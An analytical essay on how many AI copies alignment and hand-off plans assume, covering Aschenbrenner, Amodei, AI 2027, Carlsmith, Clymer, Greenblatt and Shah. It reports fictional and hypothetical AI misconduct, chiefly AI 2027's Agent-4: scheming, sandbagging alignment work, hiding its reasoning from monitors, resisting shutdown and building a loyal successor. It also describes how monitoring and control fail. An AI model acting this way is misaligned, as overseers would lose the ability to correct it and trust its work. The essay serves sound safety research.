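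In the second stage, the company would use "millions of automated AI researchers, smarter than the best AI researchers" to align vastly superhuman systems. He considered this unavoidable because he saw no way for people to align true superintelligence directly. It might have to happen within a year, during what he called an intelligence explosion, when the same kind of AI researchers would be rapidly making AI systems more capable.

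Aschenbrenner never said how many of the AI researchers should work on alignment. He wrote that companies should be willing to commit "a large fraction of their compute" to automated alignment research, if necessary. Later in the chapter he mentioned committing "a large majority", a sacrifice he said companies were not on track to make. He also wanted some of the AI researchers to work on computer security and on defences against biological attacks. He suggested that monitoring the AI systems might take as much computing power as running them, which would halve the workforce that a given number of chips could support.

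Suppose a company has computing power for 100 million human equivalents and uses half of it for monitoring. If it puts a fifth of the remaining workforce on alignment, the same share as in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 10 million human equivalents will do about 44 million researcher-years of alignment research a year. Aschenbrenner counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers working on alignment when he wrote.

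A hundredfold cut would leave about 440,000 researcher-years a year, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's argument suggests that this would be too little. His 100 million covers all of a company's AI research, whereas Leike's "thousands of years" a week was for alignment alone, so a cut would reduce the work on capabilities and alignment in the same proportion.

The figure of 100 million is therefore incidental to his alignment plan, even though the plan depends on automation. He worries about whether people can trust the research that AI systems produce. He imagines a company whose AI researchers report that the alignment measurements look good, while its staff don't really understand what is happening and a foreign rival is close behind. He also worries that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because it has fewer reliable measures of success. In that case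 AI researchers would speed up capabilities more than alignment, whether there were a million of them or 100 million. A company could make up for this by giving alignment a larger share of its computing power or by delaying its next model, but he doubted that any company was ready to do either.

### Amodei's country as the thing to be made safe

*Machines of Loving Grace* is about the benefits of AI and is not an alignment plan. *The Adolescence of Technology* addresses the risks, but in it the country of geniuses is the source of the danger. Amodei thinks a national security adviser should first ask what the country intends and whether it is hostile.

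He proposes four kinds of defence against AI systems that turn against people:

- training models to have a good and stable character, which Anthropic does partly with a written constitution that describes the values it wants its model Claude to have;
- interpretability research, to check whether the training worked and to find problems that tests miss;
- monitoring models in use and publishing any bad behaviour;
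- coordination between companies, backed by laws that begin by requiring them to be open about their safety practices.

Amodei presents these defences as jobs for AI companies and governments, and does not propose handing any of them to the country of geniuses. Anthropic studies whether its models could help with this work, and has asked elsewhere whether they could "be used to help align themselves", but Amodei's defences don't rely on such help.

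This is a little surprising, because he expects AI to do a lot of other research. He says that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, and that in one or two years a generation of models might build the next one by itself. If so, AI labour would make the country of geniuses arrive sooner, but the essay gives no estimate of how much it would speed up the defences. Amodei also wrote that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was untenable, though by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down.

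He does want powerful AI to help with later problems. It could help develop defences against biological attacks, restructure markets after many people have lost their jobs, and anticipate the side effects of very fast scientific progress. But when he discusses these problems, he assumes that people can already trust the AI, so its help would come after the main alignment problem had been solved.

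In this essay, having more copies mostly increases the danger. Amodei is skeptical of the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. He argues that AI companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few base models. Even a small share of misaligned copies, he adds, could do great harm with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against. If one in a thousand of his 50 million geniuses were misaligned, there would be 50,000 misaligned copies.

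Amodei's defences don't depend on the scale, because none of them uses the copies as alignment researchers. If the country had 500,000 inhabitants instead of 50 million, Anthropic would still have to train the model well and look inside it for signs of deception, though it would have fewer copies to monitor.

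## How many copies do published scenarios assume, and how many work on alignment?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner estimated how many AI researchers a company's hardware could run. AI 2027 is a scenario in which a company runs 200,000 copies at first and almost half a million by the end. About ten people with access to these systems work on aligning them. AI copies help them, but the scenario doesn't specify how many.

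The company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. Agent-3 starts work in March 2027 and helps build Agent-4, which follows in September. The staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a committee of company and government officials decides whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on, and within months people lose any real chance of controlling their future. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down, and people stay in charge.

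### Copies, speed and progress

| | Model | Copies | Speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30x | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50x | 50 |
| October 2027 (race) | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60x | – |
| November 2027 (race) | Agent-5 | 400,000 | – | – |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-3 | 400,000 | 75x | 200 |
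| April 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-4 | almost 500,000 | 40x | – |

The figures are not precise. In October 2027, for example, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies in one ending and half a million in the other.

The speeds mostly describe how fast a copy thinks, not how much it gets done. In March, four copies of Agent-3 match one top human coder working at 30x speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that it takes roughly eight, which would make the workforce equivalent to 25,000 coders instead of 50,000. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any person.

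Working day and night, 50,000 coders at 30x do 18,000 researcher-years of coding a day. If each copy of Agent-4 counts as one researcher, 300,000 of them at 50x do 180,000 researcher-years a day.

The September workforce equals 15 million people working around the clock, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100 million. The estimates differ mainly because he assumed that a company would use half of its chips to run AI researchers, whereas OpenBrain uses about 6% of its computing power. If OpenBrain also used half, its workforce would equal 125 million people.

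### Why so much labour yields so little progress

The fourfold speed-up in March applies to OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Overall AI progress only doubles, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which still grows at its normal rate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the small multiplier by dividing research, much as Leike did, into choosing experiments and carrying them out. In March, Agent-3 is what they call a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as the best human but much faster and in many copies. They guess it makes coding about 100 times faster.

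The rest of the work speeds up much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a typical month at an AI company in which each team trains one small model a week and, between runs, tests and debugs its code on even smaller ones. Faster coding shortens the work between runs, but not the runs themselves or the discussions about what to try next. They write that they don't know how much faster research would go overall, but their best guess is a fivefold speedup, close to the fourfold one in the story.

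OpenBrain uses more of its computing power to run experiments than to run its AI researchers. In June it uses 25% for experiments and 6% for its 250,000 copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 35% for experiments and 5 to 10% for its AI researchers. Doubling the number of copies would take computing power away from experiments or other uses.

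The story also treats research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, as scarce. In June most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute usefully, but the best still can. Without the humans, research would go half as fast, even with a quarter of a million copies of Agent-3 at work.

From June onwards, progress speeds up mainly because the models get better. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two thirds, so together they do 2.5 times as much thinking, while the progress multiplier grows from 4 to 50. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has the same pattern. They expect a multiplier of 5 from a superhuman coder, 25 from an AI that matches the best human at all AI research, and 250 from one that is vastly better. All three definitions require at least 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers,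 each working at least 30 times as fast. In a note to the scenario, they explain that multipliers above about 25 require superhuman judgement about which experiments to run.

These numbers are guesses, and in December 2025 the authors added a warning that their takeoff forecast relies heavily on intuition. But they have no obvious reason to understate what a large workforce can do, since their scenario depicts an explosion in AI capabilities. If the numbers are roughly right, 200,000 copies that lack research taste would also do less for alignment than the size of that workforce suggests.

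### Ten people and an army of copies

OpenBrain keeps its best models secret from most of its staff. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, 200 of its researchers know what these models can do. Of these, 140 work on capabilities, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on testing for dangerous abilities and similar work, and 10 on alignment. The other 10 are executives. The size of the alignment team is consistent with their 2025 estimate that real frontier companies had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI.

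The ten humans have "an army of Agent-3 copies", according to the notes. If 3% of the March workforce did alignment research, matching the share of computing that goes to alignment in the *Compute Forecast*, the team would have the equivalent of 1,500 coders sped up 30x. They could do 540 researcher-years of work a day, which would take the ten humans 54 years.

The copies can therefore code experiments very quickly, but the team can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. The ten people have to judge the solutions themselves, which limits how fast they can work.

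OpenBrain's alignment plan is the one that Leike and Sutskever announced in 2023, and each step goes somewhat wrong:

1. The company tries to align Agent-3 with existing methods. This partly works. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it tries to produce results that look good to the company, whether or not they are.
2. The company checks whether Agent-3 is aligned. The tests are inconclusive, because an honest model and a model biding its time would both pass them.
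3. The company uses Agent-3 to help align Agent-4 anyway.

Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable. Its developers trained it on a lot of capabilities work and hardly any alignment work, partly because success at alignment is harder to measure. It has also picked up the company's habit of dismissing people who worry, and adding copies would fix none of these problems.

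Each model monitors its successor. Agent-2 checks most of what Agent-3 produces, since people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-3 and other copies of Agent-4 monitor Agent-4. But Agent-4 thinks in "neuralese", strings of numbers that it passes to itself instead of written words, and Agent-3 can't follow it.

Computing power also limits how much of the AIs' work can be monitored. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if the company devotes 1% of its computing power to a monitor that needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, the monitor can check a tenth of Agent-4's computation. A fixed amount of computing power for monitoring covers a smaller share of the work as the workforce grows.

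Copies can also check one another. If an experiment is too complex for the supervisor to follow, the supervisor can have Agent-3 run it, erase Agent-3's memory, and ask again with a different explanation of its purpose. If the answers differ, the supervisor reports the discrepancy to a person. This method requires resetting a model and running it again, which isn't possible with a human researcher. It works as well with two runs as with 200,000.

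### Agent-4 solves alignment for itself

Agent-4's goals are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It does most of its alignment work as asked, because most of that work doesn't threaten these goals. It deliberately does badly at the small part that might solve the problem or expose its scheming, and a count of researcher-years would not reveal this.

Agent-3 eventually finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to fail. Agent-4 foresaw such a test, so it also underperforms on some unrelated tasks that it hopes people will use for comparison, but it guesses wrong about which ones. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that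 a real company would miss all these signs.

In the race ending, the committee accepts some quick fixes and lets Agent-4 continue. Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. Like its developers, it has to make a smarter system share its goals, and at first it knows as little as they do about how AI goals work. But according to AI 2027, Agent-4 has "resources sufficient to the task", in the form of 300,000 superhuman researchers running at 60 times human speed.

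They can do 216,000 researcher-years of work a day. By November, Agent-4 understands its own thinking well enough to rewrite much of itself in readable code. It then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to it. Agent-4 does most of this research openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like aligning Agent-5 to the company's rules.

In the race ending, automated alignment research on a huge scale succeeds, but it aligns the new system to Agent-4 instead of to humans. This is the closest the scenario comes to showing that a large enough workforce can solve alignment, though Agent-4 has other advantages. It is a better researcher than any human, and it can build copies of itself into the new system. Its copies also share the goals they are trying to pass on, so Agent-4, unlike the ten humans, doesn't face the risk that its own researchers are working against it.

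### How the slowdown ending succeeds

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the scenario, wrote the slowdown ending second, as its best guess at how people might stay in control from the same starting point.

The committee first makes it harder for Agent-4's half a million copies to coordinate by locking their shared memory. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise about fivefold. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another. The researchers find that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret AI systems and has been hiding what it learned, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

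The next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Its developers avoid training it to make its reasoning look nice, because that could teach it to hide things. It makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would notice if it plotted against anyone.

Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December. They train the model in many ways and read its thoughts each time to see which of the intended goals it has adopted. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October.

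OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies in both endings, so it doesn't succeed by running more. In the successful ending, it starts by giving up more than two thirds of its research speed in exchange for a model whose reasoning people can read, and it increases the number of people reading that reasoning from ten to several hundred. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. OpenBrain can accept even this delay only because the government has its American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

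AI systems still do all of the coding and most of the thinking, and the authors estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. The humans are involved because they don't fully trust the AI systems. Their job is to read the experiment reports and the arguments that each model is safe, and to disagree with one another about them.

This arrangement doesn't last. Safer-3 no longer thinks in a way that people can read, so the human researchers rely on Safer-2 to watch it. By April, almost half a million copies of Safer-4 are working at 40x, and the researchers can't keep up. Safer-4 appears aligned in tests, but AI systems wrote most of them. If the researchers made a mistake at an earlier step, they would have no way to find out before it was too late. OpenBrain continues because its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind.

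The ending also depends on Agent-4 accepting its own shutdown. In a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that such a capable and misaligned system would fight back. The scenario follows what might happen if it did, and assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027.

### With a hundredth as many copies

The slowdown ending would still have plenty of research labour after a hundredfold cut. In February 2028 OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed. A hundredth of that, 4,000 copies, could do 3,600 researcher-years of work a day. If "many years" of work by "hundreds" of researchers means ten years for 300 people, the total is 3,000 researcher-years, which is less than a day's raw labour for the 4,000 copies. The project would take much longer than a day because training runs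 take time and people need to read the results, but 400,000 copies would face the same delays.

In the slowdown ending, people therefore need AI researchers to solve alignment, but the number of copies isn't essential. If only OpenBrain lost 99% of its copies, it might fall behind DeepCent and feel pressure to stop being careful. But it would need the larger workforce to keep up in capabilities, not to solve alignment.

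The cut would reduce the danger somewhat by making Agent-4 easier to monitor. Three thousand copies at 60x would still do about 2,000 researcher-years of work a day, far more than ten people could follow. But with a hundredth as much computation to check, the 1% computation budget would be enough for a monitor that uses as much computation as Agent-4 to check every step. OpenBrain would still lack a monitor that it trusts and that can understand Agent-4.

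Agent-4's speed also adds to the danger. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that in two months the copies go through about a decade of shared history, which gives new ideas time to spread among them and change. At 60x speed, this would be true whether there were 3,000 copies or 300,000. The danger begins with a misaligned model that is better at AI research than anyone supervising it. A large workforce makes the model harder to watch and gives it more resources, so scale in AI 2027 contributes more to the danger than to the solution.

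### What the authors have changed since

The authors have revised their dates several times. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians had been somewhat later. A December note gives Lifland's median for the superhuman coder at publication as 2030. On 31 December 2025 they released a new model of timelines and takeoff.

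A later date wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller workforce. The *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's computing power will grow by a factor of 3.4 each year until the end of 2027. If Agent-3 arrived a year and a half late and growth continued at that rate, OpenBrain could run about six times as many copies of it, or 1.2 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the forecast projects slower growth in chip production after 2027.

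By 2026 the AI Futures Project was also publishing recommendations, which it had deliberately left out of AI 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group proposed slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

The proposal is another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify compliance. The world then spends a decade cautiously solving alignment. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain had about three months to get from Agent-4 to its first aligned model.

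## Do plans to hand alignment research over to AI say how many AIs they need?

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, pressure from a close Chinese rival leads OpenBrain's researchers to rely on AI systems whose work they can no longer follow. Several AI safety researchers have studied how a company could choose to rely on AI in this way, and what it should check first. They call this step hand-off, deferring to AI, or "passing the buck". They describe in detail what would make an AI system trustworthy enough, but say much less about how many copies a company would need. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the fullest figures in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at about 50 times human speed.

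### Speeding up research and deferring to AI

AI can speed up alignment research long before people could sensibly defer to it. Until they defer, people still choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers. After that, AI systems do both, and people would probably not notice if the systems got something important wrong.

Carlsmith wants to build an expert-level AI researcher, which he calls an "alignment MVP" after Leike's 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He treats this as a separate milestone from hand-off, which comes when people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe and good. A company could have an alignment MVP without handing off. For example, AI systems could run the whole research process while staff evaluated the results and stepped in only when they found a problem.

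Safety researcher Joshua Clymer doesn't expect a clear moment of hand-off. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he imagines a researcher whose AI agents carry out 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. The researcher still has to approve each deployment but can't keep up and wouldn't know if the agents were producing fake safety results, so in practice the company has already handed safety work over to the agents.

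Ten thousand four-hour tasks a day add up to 40,000 hours of work, or 20 researcher-years. About 170 copies running at 10 times human speed could do that much, so a workforce far smaller than any in AI 2027 would produce more work than a human supervisor could keep up with.

In a discussion of one of Clymer's later posts, one participant guessed that fairly limited AI systems could make safety work 5 to 10 times faster. These systems could complete machine-learning tasks that take a person a week, but they wouldn't have any interesting ideas. The participant stressed that AI can speed up research without being fully competitive with human researchers, but that people should defer to it only if it is fully competitive.

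By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. Another participant thought the share would have to be higher, because people lose time explaining tasks to the AI and often need to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it. This participant also doubted that week-long engineering tasks make up that much of the work needed to solve alignment.

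The guess was conditional on the AI systems being "cheap and fast enough". Price matters because a company would want to run many copies, which can directly increase the number of experiments it finishes. The systems need only limited trust because people still decide what the experiments show.

### Good enough, and then enough of it

Carlsmith says nothing about numbers in his definition of an alignment MVP. The system has to be capable of top-level research, and people have to be able to get that research out of it safely. He gives several reasons why a capable system might still not deliver:

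- it may be scheming, which means that it is secretly seeking power, and so may sabotage the research or hold back its best work;
- alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback;
- developers may not put in the tedious work of adapting the system to this particular job;
- people may be unable to tell whether the research is any good.

He looks most closely at the last of these. People can evaluate research directly or evaluate the process that produced it. Someone who can't check every claim in a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so people would have to rely more on checking the research itself.

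How well they can do this depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which he thinks resembles normal science because experiments show whether an idea works. Conceptual research is harder to judge, since people can do little more than think about it, and experts often disagree. He would therefore automate empirical research first and have AI systems do a huge amount of it to improve the methods for judging everything else, for example by testing ways to detect scheming or studying how trained behaviour carries over to new situations.

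The size of the workforce matters to his plan because one of the failures he lists is building an alignment MVP and then not doing enough research with it. This could happen if the company ran out of time or didn't invest enough computing power, money and staff. He calls such practical failures extremely serious and says he has no "fancy responses" to them. They worry him partly because safety work has to keep pace with work on capabilities.

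Carlsmith's argument therefore fails the hundredfold cut, though it is impossible to say at what number it fails. If solving alignment by the deadline took 100,000 researcher-years and the company could supply only 1,000, the company would fail in a way Carlsmith himself describes. His plan requires a large amount of labour but does not specify a number of copies.

### As safe as the people it replaces

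Clymer imagines a company that replaces its human overseers with AI agents and changes nothing else, and asks whether this makes the company's work safer than before. He thinks it does if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the job requires.

He expects the first condition to be relatively easy to check, because a company can assess AI agents much as it assesses job candidates. Its staff can talk to the agents and see how often they accept the agents' suggestions in daily work. To test agents on longer projects, the company could remove all machine-learning research from 2024 and 2025 from a model's training data, then see whether the model makes the same discoveries faster than people did.

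Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an agent may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Clymer offers four arguments that a company could combine:

1. The agents are not faking good behaviour at the start, and they keep checking one another and correcting problems as their tasks get harder.
2. Even if the agents are misaligned, they are set up to watch one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause harm. Clymer compares this to a dictator who stays in power although nearly everyone hates him.
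3. AI agents have already done the equivalent of several years of research, under human supervision, on whether to pass the buck. If they conclude that it is a good idea and more work is unlikely to change their minds, people have little left to add.
4. The agents have reasons to behave, such as a promised share in the company or a reward for reporting one another.

He considers the second and fourth arguments extra layers of defence, and would much rather rely on the agents being aligned.

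None of the four conditions specifies how many agents there should be, but the first depends on how different they are. If all the agents are copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could spread to all of them and change their values, leaving none to object, whereas human overseers might have noticed the change. Clymer therefore requires the agents' failures to be no more alike than the failures of an agent and a human would be. A few dozen agents from differently trained models might meet this condition even though a hundred thousand identical copies wouldn't.

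Clymer does mention a speed and a duration. He writes that if the agents have only six months to make superintelligence safe but work more than ten times as fast as people, they can "naively" do five years of work. This calculation leaves out the number of agents and their longer hours. One agent working day and night at 10x for six months would do 22 researcher-years of work. Clymer uses the five-year figure to argue that human researchers should concentrate on making hand-off safe and leave most of the later research to AI.

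Clymer's argument depends little on the number of copies. The company needs enough agents to do the work of the people they replace, but in raw labour, three agents at 10x speed could replace 100 people. A company with thousands of agents could lose 99% of them and still have enough. It would have trouble only if it needed the lost agents to keep up with a rival, which Clymer's two conditions don't cover.

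His critics didn't say the plan had too few agents either. In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic of such plans, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI that can. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes powerful AI is far away and holds an essay contest to find its mistakes. If the judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to reassure them.

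Clymer replied with a deliberately simplified scheme. An AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months would build one that simulates him working for six months, and so on in small steps until a simulation could do decades of work. The main danger would be that each new simulation might only be pretending to be faithful, which Clymer thought people could learn to detect.

He also suggested that ten copies working for three months each could check the competence of one that had worked for six months. Another commenter objected that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so a group of copies can't in general replace one that thinks for longer. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from ideal and said he didn't expect to use it. He would instead train AI agents to revise their opinions as reasonable people do when they get new evidence, and then let them work for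 a long time.

A third commenter raised a worry much like Leike's, that if developers catch a model planning to deceive them, training it to stop may only teach it to hide its plans better. Clymer hoped to get around this by using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked, but he accepted that this would be tricky. The main question seems to be whether this is possible, and it would be the same question for ten agents as for ten million.

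### Trust at the scale of a hundred thousand copies

Greenblatt would leave more to AI than Clymer would. The systems would do nearly all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with dangers from outside the company, and decide on strategy. People would keep the right to change the systems or shut them down, and would decide long-term questions such as how to govern the world. He mostly considers a company that has to do this in a rush, and he stresses that more time would be much safer.

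He assumes that the developers have dealt with scheming separately. Even then, the AI must do its best on work that nobody can check, such as choosing the overall strategy for managing AI risk. It also needs sound judgement, and he suggests the level of top human experts in safety research as a reasonable target. These experts disagree strongly with one another, but he thinks the judgement of any of several prominent researchers would be good enough. A poor choice among their views might make the work, say, five times slower without making it fail.

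The AI doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is aligned and wise enough to make its successors more aligned and wiser. Each generation will then be safer to rely on than the last. Greenblatt calls this condition the "basin of good deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

He gives figures for the workforce when he describes what the AI's alignment has to withstand. It must hold up in a project with "thousands to hundreds of thousands" of copies that coordinate better than people can, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which would be equivalent to a decade or two for each copy. If his range is read as roughly 1,000 to 100,000 copies, the workforce could do between 600 and 60,000 researcher-years of work a day, or between 54,000 and 5.4 million over three months.

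In this passage, more copies make the plan harder. A large society of AI systems could become an echo chamber and lose touch with reality, or a harmful idea could spread from copy to copy. Some kinds of misalignment might emerge only at large scale or after a long time, so tests on a few copies wouldn't reveal them.

Developers could rehearse part of the project. Greenblatt suggests a trial one-fifth as long as the time the AI would have after hand-off. If the AI would have five months, the trial would take one, and at 50x speed each copy would do about four years of work. The company would use fewer copies for the trial, both to save computing power and because some tasks, such as building a more powerful AI, are too dangerous to rehearse. He thinks the greater difficulty is that people might need years to check the results. Judging a project that consists largely of conceptual reasoning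 can take about as long as doing it.

Elsewhere he relies on scale as an advantage. He wants to defer to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He argues that their slower work would matter little, because the wait for human researchers will be longer than the wait for the AI. Suppose that people need 90 days to make hand-off safe, and that the AI's first task afterwards would take a year for one copy working at human speed. At 20 times that rate the AI needs 18 days, and at 500 times less than one, so the smarter and faster system reduces the total only from 108 days to 91.

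Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument depends on the AI systems being much faster than humans, and more numerous. If they weren't, he would want developers to try to make them so, since he considers many fast systems of modest ability safer than fewer, smarter ones. This is the clearest statement in any of these proposals that the number of copies matters to the argument.

Greenblatt doesn't say what share of the work should go to keeping the AI trustworthy. He calls this effort a tax, measured relative to the effort spent on making AI more capable. The tax could be close to zero, if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could be ten times the effort spent on capabilities. At a tax of 25%, trustworthiness would get a fifth of the combined effort, the same share as in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and at a tax of ten times, it would get about 91%. Greenblatt has guessed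 elsewhere that a company with automated AI research might use a fifth of its computing power to run its AI workers and three fifths for experiments, but he didn't divide either between alignment and capabilities.

He does estimate how long the AI would need. If the first systems are good enough and have a lead of about a month over the dangers they have to deal with, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks at more than 90%. They could also gain more time, for example by persuading governments to slow other developers down.

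At the top of Greenblatt's range, the hundredfold cut would leave a company with 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, and he already considers 1,000 a possible size for the project. At the bottom, it would leave ten instead of 1,000. Ten copies could do 180 researcher-years of work in a month, about as much as 2,200 people in the same time, but they would also have to develop more capable successors and defend against outside threats. Greenblatt gives no reason to expect so few copies to manage all this in a month. His argument therefore seems to need thousands of copies, but not hundreds of thousands.

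His argument depends even more on speed, which the test leaves unchanged. A hundred thousand copies at human speed would do as much raw labour as 2,000 at 50x, but each copy would do only a month of thinking per month, whereas he is counting on several years' worth.

### Is Google DeepMind planning a hand-off?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, disputes that his company's safety plan is to have AI "do our alignment homework", as people often claim of every AI company. He thinks of AI researchers much as he thinks of new staff. There is a lot of work to do, so more of them would help, especially if they were more competent than he is. A manager also has to guard against hiring someone whose work only looks good. But he thinks it would be very misleading to say that his safety plan was to hire people and have them do the work.

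Shah points to the long paper in which Google DeepMind set out its approach to safety. Under this approach, the company would try to build an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge what the model does. It would also monitor the model and restrict its access in case it was misaligned anyway. As Shah recalls, the paper mentions AI-driven alignment research mainly as a background assumption that if AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities, it could speed up safety work to match.

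Shah anticipated the objection that none of these defences could work for very powerful AI, so the plan would in effect still be to have AI solve the problem. He replied that this is the objector's belief and not the company's plan. He also expects several of the methods to keep working with much more capable models. One critic asked what Google DeepMind would do if the methods stopped working. The critic argued that people would then have to keep inventing new methods with AI and understand them well enough to stay in charge, or they would end up handing the research over to AI after all. Shah's own plan, if it counts as one, is to repeatedly forecast what AI will be able to do and work out how to deal with the risks.

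This disagreement is partly about when using AI to speed up research becomes deferring to it. AI that looks for signs of cheating in another model is clearly a tool. AI that designs a better algorithm to meet goals set by people does more of the research, and AI given only a vague instruction to make progress on interpretability does even more. Shah expects AI to help with alignment research but doesn't accept that this amounts to a plan to hand it over.

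Kokotajlo liked the comparison with hiring and added numbers to it. He asked readers to imagine a growing non-profit that gets "ten thousand copies" of each new employee, all thinking 50 times faster than anyone else. The founders want to retire and leave the organization to these employees. Any who work in human resources will choose and train the next ones, so one bad hiring decision could lead to more until the founders lose control.

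Shah replied that the chief executive of Google is already in a similar position. Kokotajlo answered that non-profits often drift from their original mission as they grow, and that a speed of 50x would make this much worse. Shah agreed that this happens but mildly disagreed that speed makes a huge difference compared with having 100 times as many employees, as some companies and governments do.

Ten thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would do the work of about 2.2 million full-time employees, so it is reasonable to compare them to a very large organization in terms of raw labour. But ten thousand copies of the same employee might all stay silent if a colleague did something clearly wrong, while many of Google's employees would object.

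Neither Shah nor Kokotajlo claimed that solving alignment would take ten thousand copies. Kokotajlo used the number to show how quickly people could lose control. The approach Shah describes could still be carried out after the hundredfold cut, because its two lines of defence don't need a large automated workforce. But the background assumption would fail if the cut applied only to safety work, which could then no longer speed up as much as capabilities work.

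### Why there are so few numbers

The table lists the figures in these proposals, including those given only as illustrations. Its values are based on the same round-number interpretations as before and on the assumption that the copies work day and night.

| | Copies | Speed | Duration | Researcher-years a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's alignment MVP | – | "much faster" than humans | – | – |
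| Clymer's overwhelmed researcher | – | – | – | 20 |
| Clymer's AI successors | – | over 10x | 6 months | – |
| Greenblatt, low end | 1,000 | 50x | months | 600 |
| Greenblatt, high end | 100,000 | 50x | months | 60,000 |
| Kokotajlo's comparison with hiring | 10,000 | 50x | – | 6,000 |

Someone who thinks trust is the main obstacle has little reason to estimate the number of copies. A company can run more copies of a model it relies on by buying or reassigning chips, while more copies of a model it can't rely on only produce more work it can't use. The slow part is finding out whether it can rely on the model, which takes human researchers months or years. By then, the company will probably have enough hardware to run far more AI researchers than there are human ones.

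But the number of copies affects how much evidence of trustworthiness a company needs. Suppose testing has shown that a model does something seriously harmful in at most one in 10,000 four-hour tasks. If the agents do 10,000 such tasks a day, as in Clymer's example, there could be one serious failure every day. At the high end of Greenblatt's range, the copies would do 30 million such tasks a day, with up to 3,000 failures. Greenblatt comes closest to dealing with this, because he requires the AI to stay trustworthy at the scale at which the company will use it.

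Clymer's standard, that the agents should be at least as safe as the people they replace, doesn't fully solve the problem. A hundred people complete 200 four-hour tasks in an eight-hour day. If they fail as often per task as the model does, they will have one serious failure about every 50 days. The agents would be just as safe on each task, but they would do 50 times as many, so the company could have 50 times as many failures to catch.

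## How many automated alignment researchers have been run so far?

Greenblatt's argument for hand-off seems to require thousands of AI researchers. In the two experiments Anthropic published in 2026, no more than twelve worked as a team. They got good results, but only on problems a computer could score, and neither experiment compared teams of different sizes.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

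In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future AI system that knows more than they do. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues had earlier worked on this problem at OpenAI.

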